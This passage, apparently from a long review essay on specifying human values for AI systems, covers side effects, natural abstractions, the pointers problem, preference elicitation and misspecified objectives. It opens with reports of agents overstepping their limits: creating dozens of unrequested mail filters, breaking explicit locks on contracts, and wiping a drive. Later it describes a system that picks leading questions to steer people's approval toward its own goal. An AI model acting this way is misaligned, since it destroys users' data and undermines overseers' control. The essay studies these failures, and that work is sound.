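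Office agents make similar mistakes. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of tests in simulated workplaces, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent mail filters when the user had asked for one clean-up. Another agent, told to secure sensitive files, also withdrew public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose. Some agents even ignored explicit locks. In one task, a document contained an instruction not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. Agents broke this rule in 0 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the software around it.

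User reports suggest that such damage also happens outside tests. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined failures reported by users of coding assistants and found that tasks which change files or settings accounted for the vast majority of severe incidents. Some users lost files they had not authorised the assistant to delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites an account of Google's coding tool Antigravity wiping an entire drive when asked to clear a project's cache. People report failures more often than uneventful sessions, so these accounts don't show how common the damage is.

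### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that nearly every action changes something. A robot wears down the floor and uses electricity, and an agent that edits a file also changes its timestamp and the free space on the disk. If all of these features are locked, no plan is safe. Designers can release such features in advance, as Zhang and his co-authors do with the robot's location, or use a penalty that tolerates small changes. Either way, somebody has to judge which changes are harmless, and that judgement may not hold everywhere. For example, using disk space is harmless until the agent fills the disk. Still, releasing a few broad categories is much easier than listing everything of value.

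An agent may also have to ask too many questions. Asking only about relevant features helps the robot with its carpet, but an agent tidying a folder of 2,000 files may have a reason to change every one. Zhang and his co-authors suggest using connections between features. If all boxes have the same status, for example, the robot needs to ask about only one. Similarly, a user could release a whole folder, or every file that the agent itself created. But broad permissions can cover things the user forgot were there. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects complaints, including one about a coding agent that asked for approval of every edit after the user had allowed them all, and another about the same agent changing files without being told to while a setting approved its edits automatically.

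If the agent backs up each file before changing it, it can reverse the change and needs to ask permission only for what it can't undo, such as sending an email. The backup protects the user only if she notices the damage while the copy still exists, and she is less likely to look for damage when the task appears to have succeeded.

People also want some changes that they never request. Someone who asks a programmer to rename a function expects the programmer to update the code that uses it. An agent that preserves everything people have not released would ask first, which is a small nuisance. The same caution is more serious in a household robot that finds a pan on fire and leaves the stove alone because nobody has released it. Inferring wanted changes, as in the battery example, would help, but Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should act on such inferences, because it might carry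 out the inferred task instead of the one it was given. An agent that guesses what else its user would like may also set up permanent mail filters for someone who wanted a single clean-up.

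## Relying on concepts the system already has

An agent that guesses at people's unstated wants needs some understanding of people, and current systems get much of that from their training. A language model learns by predicting the next words in a large amount of human writing. To predict how a customer's complaint will continue, it helps to distinguish a caller who was satisfied from one who was only being polite. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned something close to what people mean by "satisfied", and the same goes for happiness or harm. Designers could then refer to the system's existing concept of satisfaction instead of defining it or listing its signs.

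Relying on existing concepts would remove most of the difficulty that Yudkowsky calculated for pictures of smiles. If each label halves the possibilities, singling out the right way to sort the pictures would take 2^65,536 labels. A system that already has a million concepts, and only has to work out which one people mean, needs about 20 well-chosen labels. Children seem to learn words in a similar way. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they heard it.

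The 20 labels are enough only if they distinguish between the concepts. If smiles and contentment always occur together, both concepts fit every label. But people can now use a word to specify which one they mean, provided that the word corresponds to the right variable inside the system.

### Why different learners might share concepts

A system could predict people perfectly without using their concepts. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a help desk's callers would predict their smiles and clicks, and it would contain their contentment in the same sense that their bodies do. But to refer to contentment, a designer would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules count. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes this point in *Alignment By Default*, then argues that it is likely to be easier to do this in real systems than in the simulation.

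Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners in the same world settle on similar high-level summaries of it. For example, the exact positions of a tree's molecules make no detectable difference to anything far away, because random movements in the air swamp their effects. But a few facts about the tree, such as its height and species, still help predict things at a distance. A system with limited memory can't track every molecule, so it predicts best by keeping those facts and dropping the rest. Which facts remain useful depends mostly on the world rather than the learner, so people and machines should keep roughly the same ones. As evidence, he cites neural networks of various designs that represent trees simply, such as by the activity of one neuron or a pattern across a few.

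It is less obvious that this applies to human values, which are a jumble of drives left by evolution. Wentworth replies that a tree is also a jumble left by evolution, and "tree" is still a good summary of it. He thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, and gives about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will represent human values simply.

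A person's values are harder to identify than a tree's branching pattern. A learner can check its idea of the pattern against visible branches, but a person's behaviour usually fits several accounts of what she values. A concept such as justice may also depend on human instincts and history, so a system without them may not learn it. Training on human writing encourages a system to learn the concept, because the system has to predict what people who use it will write. There is therefore a stronger case for relying on a language model's grasp of human concepts than for expecting every intelligent system to share those concepts.

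### When a concept is certain to translate

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that learners share concepts from his mathematical description of those concepts. The mathematics gives conditions under which a concept in one learner must also be present in another.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners that make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2, such as the states of two distant chunks of a gas. Each learner explains the connection between the chunks with hidden variables of its own. Let Λ be a concept that one learner uses. The other learner's variables are certain to determine Λ, whatever those variables are, exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

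mediation: P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

Mediation means that, given Λ, one chunk provides no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either chunk alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, when the gas is in thermal equilibrium. Both chunks have the same temperature, and nothing else about the molecules in one helps to predict the molecules in the other.

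The result follows because the other learner's variables must contain all the information that the two chunks share, or they would not fully explain the connection. Either chunk reveals the temperature, so the temperature is part of that shared information, and the variables must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary. The other learner might use the whole state of either chunk as its hidden variable, so a concept is certain to translate only if each chunk alone determines it. The result still holds approximately when a concept nearly meets the conditions.

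Suppose a designer wants to know whether a help-desk system has a concept of contentment. Let X1 be what a caller says on the phone and X2 what she does the next day. If contentment met both the redundancy and mediation conditions, any system that made the same predictions and fully explained the connection between X1 and X2 would contain the concept in some form. But a polite caller may hide her feelings on the phone, which violates redundancy. A promised refund may affect both what callers say and what they do, even among those who are equally content, which violates mediation. Wentworth and Lorell accept that for many observations no concept meets the conditions.

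Even when one does, the designer knows only that a translation exists and still has to find it. If smiles match contentment perfectly in the observations, each determines the other, so the designer can't use the theorem to tell them apart.

### What people's values refer to

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why the translation is hard to find. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They want the happiness itself, including that of strangers they will never meet, and not only a belief in it. To help them, an AI system has to find whatever in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to these things in theirs. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

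Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't solve this problem, because people can rate only what they notice. Suppose a help-desk supervisor judges plans from summaries of 100 calls. One plan leaves 80 callers content, and she estimates 75. Another leaves 50 content but omits complaints from the summaries, and she estimates 90. A system that learns from her ratings will choose the second plan, although she wants the first. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds. They rank worlds low if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but overlook killings that the pictures don't show. The AI therefore learns that people want mass killings kept out of the news. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that a system relying only on such feedback will optimise people's estimates of what they value.

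Designers could avoid this by referring directly to happiness in the system's model, if the model contains something that matches it. There may be no match when someone values something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. If the system adopts her model of the world, it will predict badly, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what she values.

An early attempt to carry a goal from one model to another is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). It translates each state s of the new model into states of the old one and then applies the old score U:

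new score of s = U(φ(s))

Here φ gives a probability for each old state, so the new score is an average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the old model has only two states, "content", which scores 1, and "not content", which scores 0, while the new model describes brain activity. If φ matches a pattern of activity to "content" with a probability of 0.9, that pattern scores 0.9. The method looks for the φ that makes the two models' predictions about the system's observations as similar as possible, without using the names of the states. If contentment and smiling have always led to the same observations, either is an equally good match. The method also has to translate every new state into old ones, so it returns a score even when the thing people valued never existed.

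Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the problem's name, replied that no general rule for matching models should settle such cases. People have often discovered that something they valued wasn't real and have had to decide what to do about it. He proposed that the system learn how people would, on reflection, want it to handle such a discovery. Someone who cared about her grandmother's ghost, for example, might want the system to preserve her grandmother's letters instead. Like Armstrong's proposal to extend concepts by people's meta-preferences, this depends on people having such preferences.

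### When approval is the better match

*Alignment By Default* describes how a system might come to pursue the right concept without anyone locating that concept inside it. Developers first train the system to predict, and it forms a simple representation of what people value. They then train it further on examples of what people want. Because the system already has a suitable concept, using it may be the easiest way to do well on the examples.

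But a system that predicts people well also has a concept of what they will approve, and that concept may fit the examples better than contentment does. Suppose supervisors label 1,000 calls, and in 50 of them the caller sounded pleased but was miserable. If the supervisors label all 50 as good and make no other mistakes, contentment matches 950 labels and "what supervisors approve" matches all 1,000, so training will favour approval. If the 50 errors were random instead, no concept could predict them, and approval would have no advantage.

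Wentworth therefore thinks the labels must be accurate enough to favour human values over other concepts, but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced them. He accepts that such labels may not exist. He gives a 70 per cent chance that the system represents human values simply and, if it does, a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the method succeeds. His overall estimate is about 10 per cent.

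Trial and error may not help much, because developers who keep the systems that seem to do what they want will also keep any that have learned to look good. *Alignment By Default* has no built-in way to detect the difference. Some evidence on this now comes from systems that can state the intended aim but pursue the score.

### Letting a language model choose the features

Designers can also use a language model's concepts without looking inside it, by asking it questions. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), Andi Peng and her co-authors built a system that describes a robot's scene in text, asks a language model which features matter for the instruction, and removes the others from the robot's input. In their experiments, the resulting inputs were similar to ones that people had designed and took much less time to produce. The robots also coped better with misleading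 features.

A mask can determine weights that the examples leave open. In the earlier formula for smiles and contentment, the 60 good cases required only that w1 + w2 = 1. Masking the smile removes w1, so the same cases set w2, the weight on contentment, to 1. But if the language model masks contentment by mistake, the smile gets all the weight and the formula still fits every example. The robot that Merker and her co-authors built uses a milder form of masking that doesn't delete any features.

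A language model's idea of what matters may also reflect most people rather than the particular user. The model would probably mask a help desk's hold music as incidental, since few callers choose a company for its music. For a caller with poor hearing, though, the music may matter more than the wait, because the sound makes it hard to tell when someone has picked up.

### Learning weights from a model's answers

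Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a procedure in which a language model can supply both the features and the answers to comparison queries. They tried it on lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. Two copies of the model, Gemini 3, first work out the features together. They drop any objective the system can't measure and write a short program to measure each of the others. For lockdown rules, the features might include the share of people critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The model also guesses the range of values each feature could take.

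The system then draws random values from these ranges to create imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. This doesn't require running a policy or a simulation. It compares many pairs of these outcomes and asks about the pair whose ranking is most uncertain under the remaining possible weights. If the difference in score between two outcomes could be anywhere from −2 to 5, either could rank higher, so the answer will rule out some weights. If the difference must be between 1 and 100, the same outcome ranks higher under all the possible weights, so the system has no reason to ask.

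Finally, a language model uses a description of the person's aims to predict which outcome she would prefer. The system runs this query three times and takes the majority answer.

The researchers tested two true reward functions for each task. They had a language model describe the aims behind each one, to imitate what a careful person might write. They then compared the procedure with asking the model to write a reward function directly from the same description. To score each method, they measured how closely the learned and true reward functions agreed in ranking 500 simulated runs. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the results for four of the six reward functions.

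| Task and aim | Written directly | Learned from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: low cost and low risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lockdown: few critical cases, light and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Motorway: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

If ties are ignored, a score of 0.27 means that the two rankings agree on about 64 per cent of pairs, and 0.85 means about 93 per cent. The gain was therefore large for the health-risk aim and small where the model could already write a good reward function. When the motorway aim balanced speed against safe distances, the procedure did worse than the directly written function, which scored 0.27. The procedure's ranking was almost unrelated to the true one.

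The model's choice of features made a large difference. In a separate test with simulated preferences, the researchers replaced its list with the raw measurements from the insulin simulator. The scores for the two insulin aims fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. The system used up questions on the many irrelevant measurements in the raw list.

The experiments also give some evidence about the model's default priorities. Without a description of the person's aims, it scored 0.67 for average motorway speed but showed at best weak agreement with the aim of limiting the cost of insulin and the risk of death. With a description, its score for the insulin aim rose to 0.79. The model may assume that patients care about health more broadly and less about price, but the researchers ran each condition only three times and the results varied widely.

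The descriptions came from the true reward functions, so they probably left out less than people would. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people themselves could judge the imagined outcomes, since many may be physically impossible.

### Whether a model's answers fit together

The learned weights depend on how good the model's answers are. Several other systems, including LISTEN and LILO, also use a language model to judge options for a person based on a description of her preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether such answers are consistent with one another.

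They asked about money in two ways. They asked for the most a person would pay for an item, and they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make her indifferent between it and another. Suppose room A costs $200 and room B costs $250, and the model answers that she would pay up to $300 for A and $380 for B. She would then gain $100 from A and $130 from B, so the price of B could rise by $30 before she was indifferent. If the model answers the second question by saying that B would have to become $20 cheaper, that implies she prefers A, which contradicts its earlier answers.

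The researchers wrote three descriptions of a person's preferences for each of three markets: flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each. For every description, they looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted the average answers. Each item could have any value, so the test did not depend on assumptions about features. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values could explain the answers for any of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four descriptions.

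The size of the mismatch varied. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different structure. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons. In one to six of the 48, they clearly favoured opposite offers. The researchers also compared offers through an intermediate offer and added up the answers. For most models this produced fewer conflicts, and it rarely reversed a preference.

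Repeating the same question doesn't remove such conflicts. Fifteen repetitions average out random variation, but each kind of question can still lead to its own stable answer. Taking the majority of three answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, has the same limit. They also propose a way of finding weights from a language model's answers that assumes every answer is correct, but no set of weights can satisfy answers that contradict one another. Their system uses only one kind of question and doesn't elicit prices, so the audit doesn't show that its answers conflict, but it does give designers a reason to check whether another kind of question would lead to different weights.

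People contradict themselves about prices too, and Ford and colleagues did not test people, so their audit cannot show whether the models are worse. Consistent answers also would not show that a model understood the person. A model that always assumed the tastes of a typical traveller could pass every test and still book a dawn flight for someone who would pay a great deal to avoid one. Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's answers against people's own judgements where possible. For a single user, this could mean asking her some of the same questions.

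## The case that no list of features is enough

Sceptics doubt that a system could safely act on any list of features, whether the list comes from people's answers, their choices or a language model. They argue that the system will sacrifice whatever the list leaves out, that asking people about their values already requires some knowledge of those values, and that preferences over features are the wrong target.

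### What happens to omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content variety and the community's well-being. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only those two.

Suppose the site has 100 units of attention and page space to divide among the four features, and each feature is worth the square root of the units it gets:

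score = √revenue + √engagement + √variety + √well-being

Each extra unit therefore adds less than the one before. An equal split gives each feature 25 units, which are worth 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement gives those two features 50 units each, which are worth about 7.1. The other two features get no units and add nothing, so the total is about 14.1.

The system may improve the site before making it worse. If revenue and engagement start with 10 units each and the other two with 40 each, the true score is about 19.0. It rises to 20 as the system evens out the units, then falls to 14.1 as the system keeps moving units to revenue and engagement. Designers who stopped checking halfway would conclude that the goal was working.

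The general result assumes that people always want more of each feature, that the features compete for limited resources, and that the system maximises a score that counts only some of them. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted feature must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower that feature further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

The damage depends on how far an omitted feature can fall. On the website, no feature can fall below zero, so the loss is at most about 5.9. Losses can be much larger when a feature can go negative, as a bank balance can with debt. Suppose a company has 100 units of money, and its system maximises service quality while ignoring the bank balance. The score is the square root of what the system spends on service, plus 0.1 for each unit in the bank. The best plan spends 25 units and keeps 75, for a score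 of 12.5. A system that can't borrow spends all 100, for a score of 10. If it can borrow 1,000, the score is about −67, and if it can borrow 10,000, about −900.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit of this kind exactly when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level. Every incomplete goal then leads to a score lower than any that someone names, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition fails if each unit is worth the same whichever feature it goes to. On the website, 100 units would then be worth 100 whether the system spread them over two features or four.

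The easiest assumption to question is that features compete. Rested staff answer more calls, so letting staff rest helps a system maximise calls answered, even if nobody listed rest as a feature. But this protects the staff only while rest is the most efficient way to get calls answered.

In one of the paper's remedies, the system keeps every omitted feature at its starting level, so any rise in its score is a real gain. This is safe, but it can prevent improvements. With 40 units locked in variety and 40 in well-being, only 20 are left for revenue and engagement. Each already has 10, which is the best split, so the true score stays at 19.0. The system also has to hold unnamed features steady, which is the aim of penalties on side effects.

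People could instead revise the list at regular intervals, each time naming the features where an extra unit would do the most good. They would start with revenue and engagement and stop the system when all four features had 25 units. This works only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can reach the best possible state by combining the remedies. At each step, people name the features where an extra unit would do the most and the least good, and the system holds the rest steady. But to choose those features, people have to know how much every feature currently matters, including those they leave off the list. So the method doesn't help with a feature that nobody has thought of, though it does help people who know what they care about but can't give the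 system all of it at once.

### Complete lists with the wrong weights

A list can also include every feature but get the trade-offs between them wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, after the philosopher Neth criticised the earlier model for considering only goals that leave features out. In their example, a restaurant's system values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, as the owners do. Better ingredients cost more, so the system must choose between many cheap meals and fewer good ones. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any plan that cannot improve on one feature without losing some of the other, some score that values both features ranks that plan highest. This includes the plan that serves the most meals and satisfies nobody.

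Small errors in the weights may still do little harm. Suppose the website's system counts revenue and engagement twice as heavily as variety and well-being. It gives the first two 40 units each and the others 10 each, for a true score of 19.0. If it instead counts revenue and engagement ten times as heavily as the other two, variety and well-being get about half a unit each, and the true score falls to about 15.5.

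Errors can matter more when rewards build up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent can do so once every 100 steps, an average of 1 per step. If designers mistakenly give the intermediate state, which is only a means to the goal, a reward of 5, the agent can earn 5 on every step by staying there, and it never goes on to the goal.

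Cross and colleagues also consider ratings that match people's values in nearly every case. In their railway example, a system can set two switches in four ways. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. A system whose ratings match the first three but put the crash at 1.0 will cause the crash. One badly overrated outcome is enough to cause this kind of failure, so with more possible outcomes, the share of wrong ratings can be arbitrarily small.

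This proves that a disastrous score can pass a strict test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues accept that the score they construct is unnatural. A score that is never far wrong is safe to maximise. For example, if it is always within 0.05 of the true value, the outcome it ranks highest is at most 0.1 worse than the best. The danger comes from the largest error on any outcome the system can reach, and a test on ordinary cases doesn't measure that.

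Designers can therefore reduce the danger by limiting how hard the system searches. Cross and colleagues suggest the quantiliser, a design that Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 per cent of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If one action in a million is disastrous but scores highest, a maximiser will choose it, while the quantiliser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable maximiser needs an astronomical amount of information about people's goals to avoid catastrophe, but that an agent with limited capabilities can improve on the present with much less.

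Defenders of asking people what they value, inferring it from their choices, keeping several readings of it open, or preserving what already exists can reply that none of these methods recommends maximising a fixed, incomplete list. People can add a feature when they notice that it is missing. A reward model fitted to choices between whole replies may respond to features that nobody named. A system that keeps several readings open avoids plans that score badly on any of them, and a system that preserves what exists leaves unlisted features alone. This reply refutes the claim that every method based on features ends in disaster. But each method has to catch an omission before the system has done much damage, and a more capable system leaves less time for that.

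### What a system has to know before it asks

Armstrong argues that a system can't safely ask people about missing features unless it already knows a good deal about their values. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, he considers a proposal from Rohin Shah, who led the work on reading preferences from the state of the world. Under this proposal, the system explains the options and their consequences and asks people which they prefer, so it doesn't have to work out their values in advance. If their answer would depend on the wording, it asks how they would like the question put.

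Armstrong objects that even deciding when to ask takes knowledge of values. A robot's question "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually pointless, but it is vital if a cat is stuck between the robot and the wall. A robot that doesn't know people care about cats has no reason to ask. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar point about choosing what to ask. To find out whether someone values integrity, one might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure. But only someone who already has the concept of integrity would know that these questions reveal it.

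The system then has to interpret the answer. A caller who says a delay was "fine" may mean it or may just be polite. The system can't tell which from her behaviour without some assumption about how she turns what she wants into words and actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations doesn't supply that assumption. The same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her aims sensibly and a person with the opposite aims who always picks the worst way to achieve them.

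A capable system may also foresee how the wording of a question will affect the answer. Suppose a help-desk system can ask people either "Should callers leave smiling?" or "Should staff make unhappy callers smile?" Its goal will be either smiles or contentment, depending on the answers. It predicts a 90 per cent chance of smiles if it asks the first question, which is leading, and 10 per cent if it asks the second, which is blunter. It could earn 100 points if the goal is smiles and 10 if the goal is contentment. If it chooses the question that it expects to earn more points, the leading question is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 points and the blunter one only 19. It therefore asks the leading question, and people approve a goal that the system has in effect chosen.

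In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong proposes giving the system examples of questions and answers that people have labelled as manipulative or honest. The system would prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. It could also suggest new questions for people to label, but would have to request those labels honestly too. He thinks this stops working when the system can get any answer by choosing among questions that all count as honest, including answers about what counts as manipulation. People's answers could then teach it nothing, because it could have got the opposite answer by asking a different question. At that point, Armstrong would have the system extend people's values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

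The remedy may fail earlier than that, because the system also learns the concept "manipulative" from examples. If the manipulative questions in the examples all contain flattery or loaded words, the system may learn to avoid flattery and loaded words but still steer people by what it leaves out.

A reader of the post suggested that the part of the system that picks questions should not share the goals of the part that makes other decisions. In the help-desk example, a question-picker whose goals did not include smiles would have no reason to favour the leading question, although it might still mislead people by accident. Steven Byrnes proposed that a system should check its own plans and reject any that even slightly resemble something its supervisor would dislike. This check could catch a case that worried Armstrong, in which a persuasive video's colours happen to hypnotise one particular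 viewer. A human judge would miss the trick, but the system could detect it by checking the plan as it understands it, as long as it has the right concept of what the supervisor would dislike.

Another reader disputed the charge of circularity, arguing that Alice can help Bob without knowing what he would value after long reflection, because she knows roughly when to check with him and how to ask without pressuring him. Armstrong answered that she couldn't do this for a sufficiently alien being, since she would read human motives into its behaviour. The reader replied that Alice would first learn how the alien thinks, and be very conservative until she had.

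The reader's argument is stronger here. Understanding how people express themselves takes much less knowledge than knowing everything they value, and language models have learned a lot about it from human writing. Armstrong accepts that a system needs only enough knowledge to work out the rest, and suggests that better questions and better knowledge of values could improve each other. His point about steering is harder to answer, because a system that understands people better can also better predict what they will say.

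### Preferences as the wrong target

Even questions asked honestly might collect the wrong information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of which options they chose isn't enough to work out how they would want a system to decide a new case.

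Features can partly represent reasons, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that they are enough. Whether a research paper is novel depends on what other people have already published, and whether an action is helpful depends on what the other person was trying to do. Judging whether everyone could act in a certain way requires imagining everyone doing so. None of these is a simple property that a system could observe in the outcome. Values such as keeping a promise also concern how events unfold over time, so a score calculated one moment at a time can't express them unless the description of the present includes the promise.

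A weighted sum also assumes that people can always trade one value for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equal, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Fixed weights can't describe such a person, because a weighted sum always ranks one option higher or scores the two equally.

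Preferences also change, and people may come to accept oppressive conditions because they expect nothing better. It is then unclear whether a system should satisfy the preferences they have now or the ones they might otherwise have had.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept using scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost. For a general assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Such an assistant would be open about its uncertainty, help with hard choices without pretending one option is best, let the user's values develop without manipulating her, and refuse to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally want it.

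Edelman and colleagues add that people's preferences reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as their values. Someone may open an app looking for meaningful connection and end up scrolling for hours, while the company counts her as a daily active user. Economists have tried to exclude choices that people make under addiction or without full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to exclude requires a view of what is good for people, which preferences don't provide.

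Many developers now write down values as principles for language models. Edelman and colleagues argue that this text lacks internal structure. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The instructions don't define how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity, so the model falls back on patterns from its training and may decide differently next time. If developers add "be safe" after a harmful reply, they can't predict how it will interact with "be helpful". People asked for their values may also offer slogans such as "family values", which could express loyalty to a political group or a considered view about children's welfare.

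Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. One version accepts only criteria that are part of living well, and rejects those that merely lead to something else, such as acquiring wealth. They describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, including how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. The method filters out slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and elicits what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether they are kind or supportive.

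People who favour asking about features can accept much of this. Keeney's method of repeatedly asking "why" already separates means from ends, and a caller who is asked about flattery can say she doesn't endorse it. A feature can also be something no camera could detect, such as "helped the caller with what she was trying to do", if a language model can judge it well enough. A system that keeps several readings can even represent someone who has no fixed exchange rate between freedom and security. It can hold a range of weights and leave the choice to her when different weights in the range favour different options.

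The proposed alternatives also face the problem of telling endorsed features from incidental ones. If an assistant learns good assistance from people's judgements, and the good examples also contain praise, it may learn to praise. A thick model may describe the target better, but developers still have to connect its terms to something the system can recognise. Edelman and colleagues call these models "still mostly theoretical". The more practical gain comes from limiting a system's role. A travel-booking system that cannot act outside its task has fewer ways to exploit an error in its score.

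### Whether language models make value less fragile

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by a slightly altered version of it could contain almost nothing worthwhile. In one of his examples, a system that lacks the human dislike of boredom fills the future with a single excellent experience, repeated for ever. But this system leaves out one value entirely, so the example is weak evidence about what happens when a system gets many values slightly wrong.

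Some people think that language models have weakened the argument. *fragility of value vs llms*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, imagines describing a world to a model trained on many moral opinions and asking it whether a human would find that world more beautiful than today's, and guesses that the model would not do terribly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett discusses whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should change their views, given that GPT-4 follows directions and respects moral constraints fairly well. He argues that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than they expected, though he does not claim they believed AI would never understand those values. If a model can judge outcomes roughly as people do, developers can refer to its judgement without writing out everything people care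 about, but this does not ensure that a system would act on that judgement.

Barnett is right that this is progress. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody could give a machine even a rough version of human values. But a model's judgement can be hard to turn into a score. In the insulin experiments, for example, a language model did poorly on the low-risk aim when it wrote the reward function directly, although its answers about particular outcomes led to a good reward function.

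Good answers to ordinary questions are also weak evidence of how a model will perform under strong maximisation. A capable system would search for whatever the model overrates most, such as the crash that the railway system rated above a safe journey. The LessWrong question acknowledges this weakness, but its author thinks that models seem to be growing more robust as developers use more computing power, and that developers can already detect unfamiliar cases fairly well. That robustness would have to hold in the cases that a maximiser's search turns up.

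One reply to *fragility of value vs llms* proposes using a language model only as a first guess at human values, for a system that keeps learning. The guess would have to be good enough to prevent disaster while the system learns. It would also have to include people's wish for honesty and for the ability to shut the system down, and the fact that they can't fully describe their own values. Language models make this plan more plausible, because the first guess can contain errors as long as the system stays open to correction. If developers gave the same guess to a powerful maximiser as its final goal, a single overrated outcome could still cause a disaster.

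## Whether people can say what they care about

A system that stays open to correction depends on people to point out its mistakes. Most of the methods covered so far also ask people, at some stage, which features matter. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people know. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements. On this view, people explain a choice by drawing on a plausible theory of why someone would make it. The explanation is accurate when that theory happens to be right, but it misses influences people wouldn't suspect.

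A help-desk caller who gives a call a high rating might say she did so because the agent solved her problem. That is the usual reason for a high rating, so she might give it even if the agent's flattery had raised her rating. If she is only applying a common theory about callers, an outsider who knows the theory should be able to explain her rating about as well as she can. Researchers can therefore test whether people do this by comparing their reports about their own choices with outsiders' guesses.

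### Features that people can see and name

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that made this comparison with 1,144 people. Of these, 723 each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people to notice how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

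The researchers then used each person's choices to work out how much weight they had given each attribute. They allowed for common shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute or giving several attributes equal weight. Earlier tests had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, but only 40 per cent of the people in these studies did so. So some of the older evidence against self-knowledge may have come from comparing people's reports with the wrong model of their choices.

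The table shows the average correlation between the reported and fitted weights. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Choices | Everyone | Without people who used one attribute | Each person's three highest-weighted attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
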